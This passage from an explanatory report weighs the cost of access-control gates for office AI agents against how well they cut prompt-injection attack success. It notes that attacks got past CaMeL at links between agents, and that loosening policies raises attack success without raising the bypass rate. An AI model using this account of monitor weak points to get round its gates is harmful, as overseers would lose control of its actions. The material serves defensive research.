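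Other designs reduce task success by less. *Bounded Agents* reports a loss of 8.6 points. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports a gain. Its data-flow rules raised average task success by 12.7% and cut attack success by 23.7%, although they were too strict for one of the models. A gain is plausible because attacks also interfere with legitimate work. In *AgentSys*, the unprotected agent completed 64% of its tasks without attacks and 48% under attack. An office that expects attacks should therefore compare its protected assistant with the 48% figure.

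How a system handles a refusal also affects how much work the agent completes. The system in *APPA* tells a blocked agent what it may do instead. In one test, the agent completed only 35 per cent of its tasks without this help, though no attack succeeded with or without it.

Dividing the work among several agents is another way to preserve usefulness, because a confidential label then spreads to less of the work. But according to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents that can all talk to one another have 45 links, and twenty have 190. The attacks that got past CaMeL succeeded at links like these, so an office that divides its work this way also adds places where its gate can fail.

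### Whether operators widen the rules

Operators who lose a fifth of their completed tasks to the gate have a good reason to loosen it. No study seems to have tracked how often operators of AI agents do this. The nearest evidence is that Google, after its 2025 outage, promised to make Service Control fail open, but that change concerned quotas, not an AI agent's permissions.

Xiang's prototype shows that loosening a policy can let more attacks succeed. The success rate was 2.1 per cent under a strict policy that allowed 12 types of permission and 7.4 per cent under a looser one that allowed 31. No actions bypassed the gate under either policy, so an operator who watched only the bypass rate would miss the increase.

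Even so, 7.4 per cent is much lower than the 34.8 per cent Xiang measured without the fixed rules. If the two figures are comparable, the average successful attack would have to do nearly five times as much damage for the office to be worse off with a loose gate than without the rules. Adding a few colleagues to the address list is unlikely to increase the damage that much, but giving the assistant the login key again because the gate seems to be working could.
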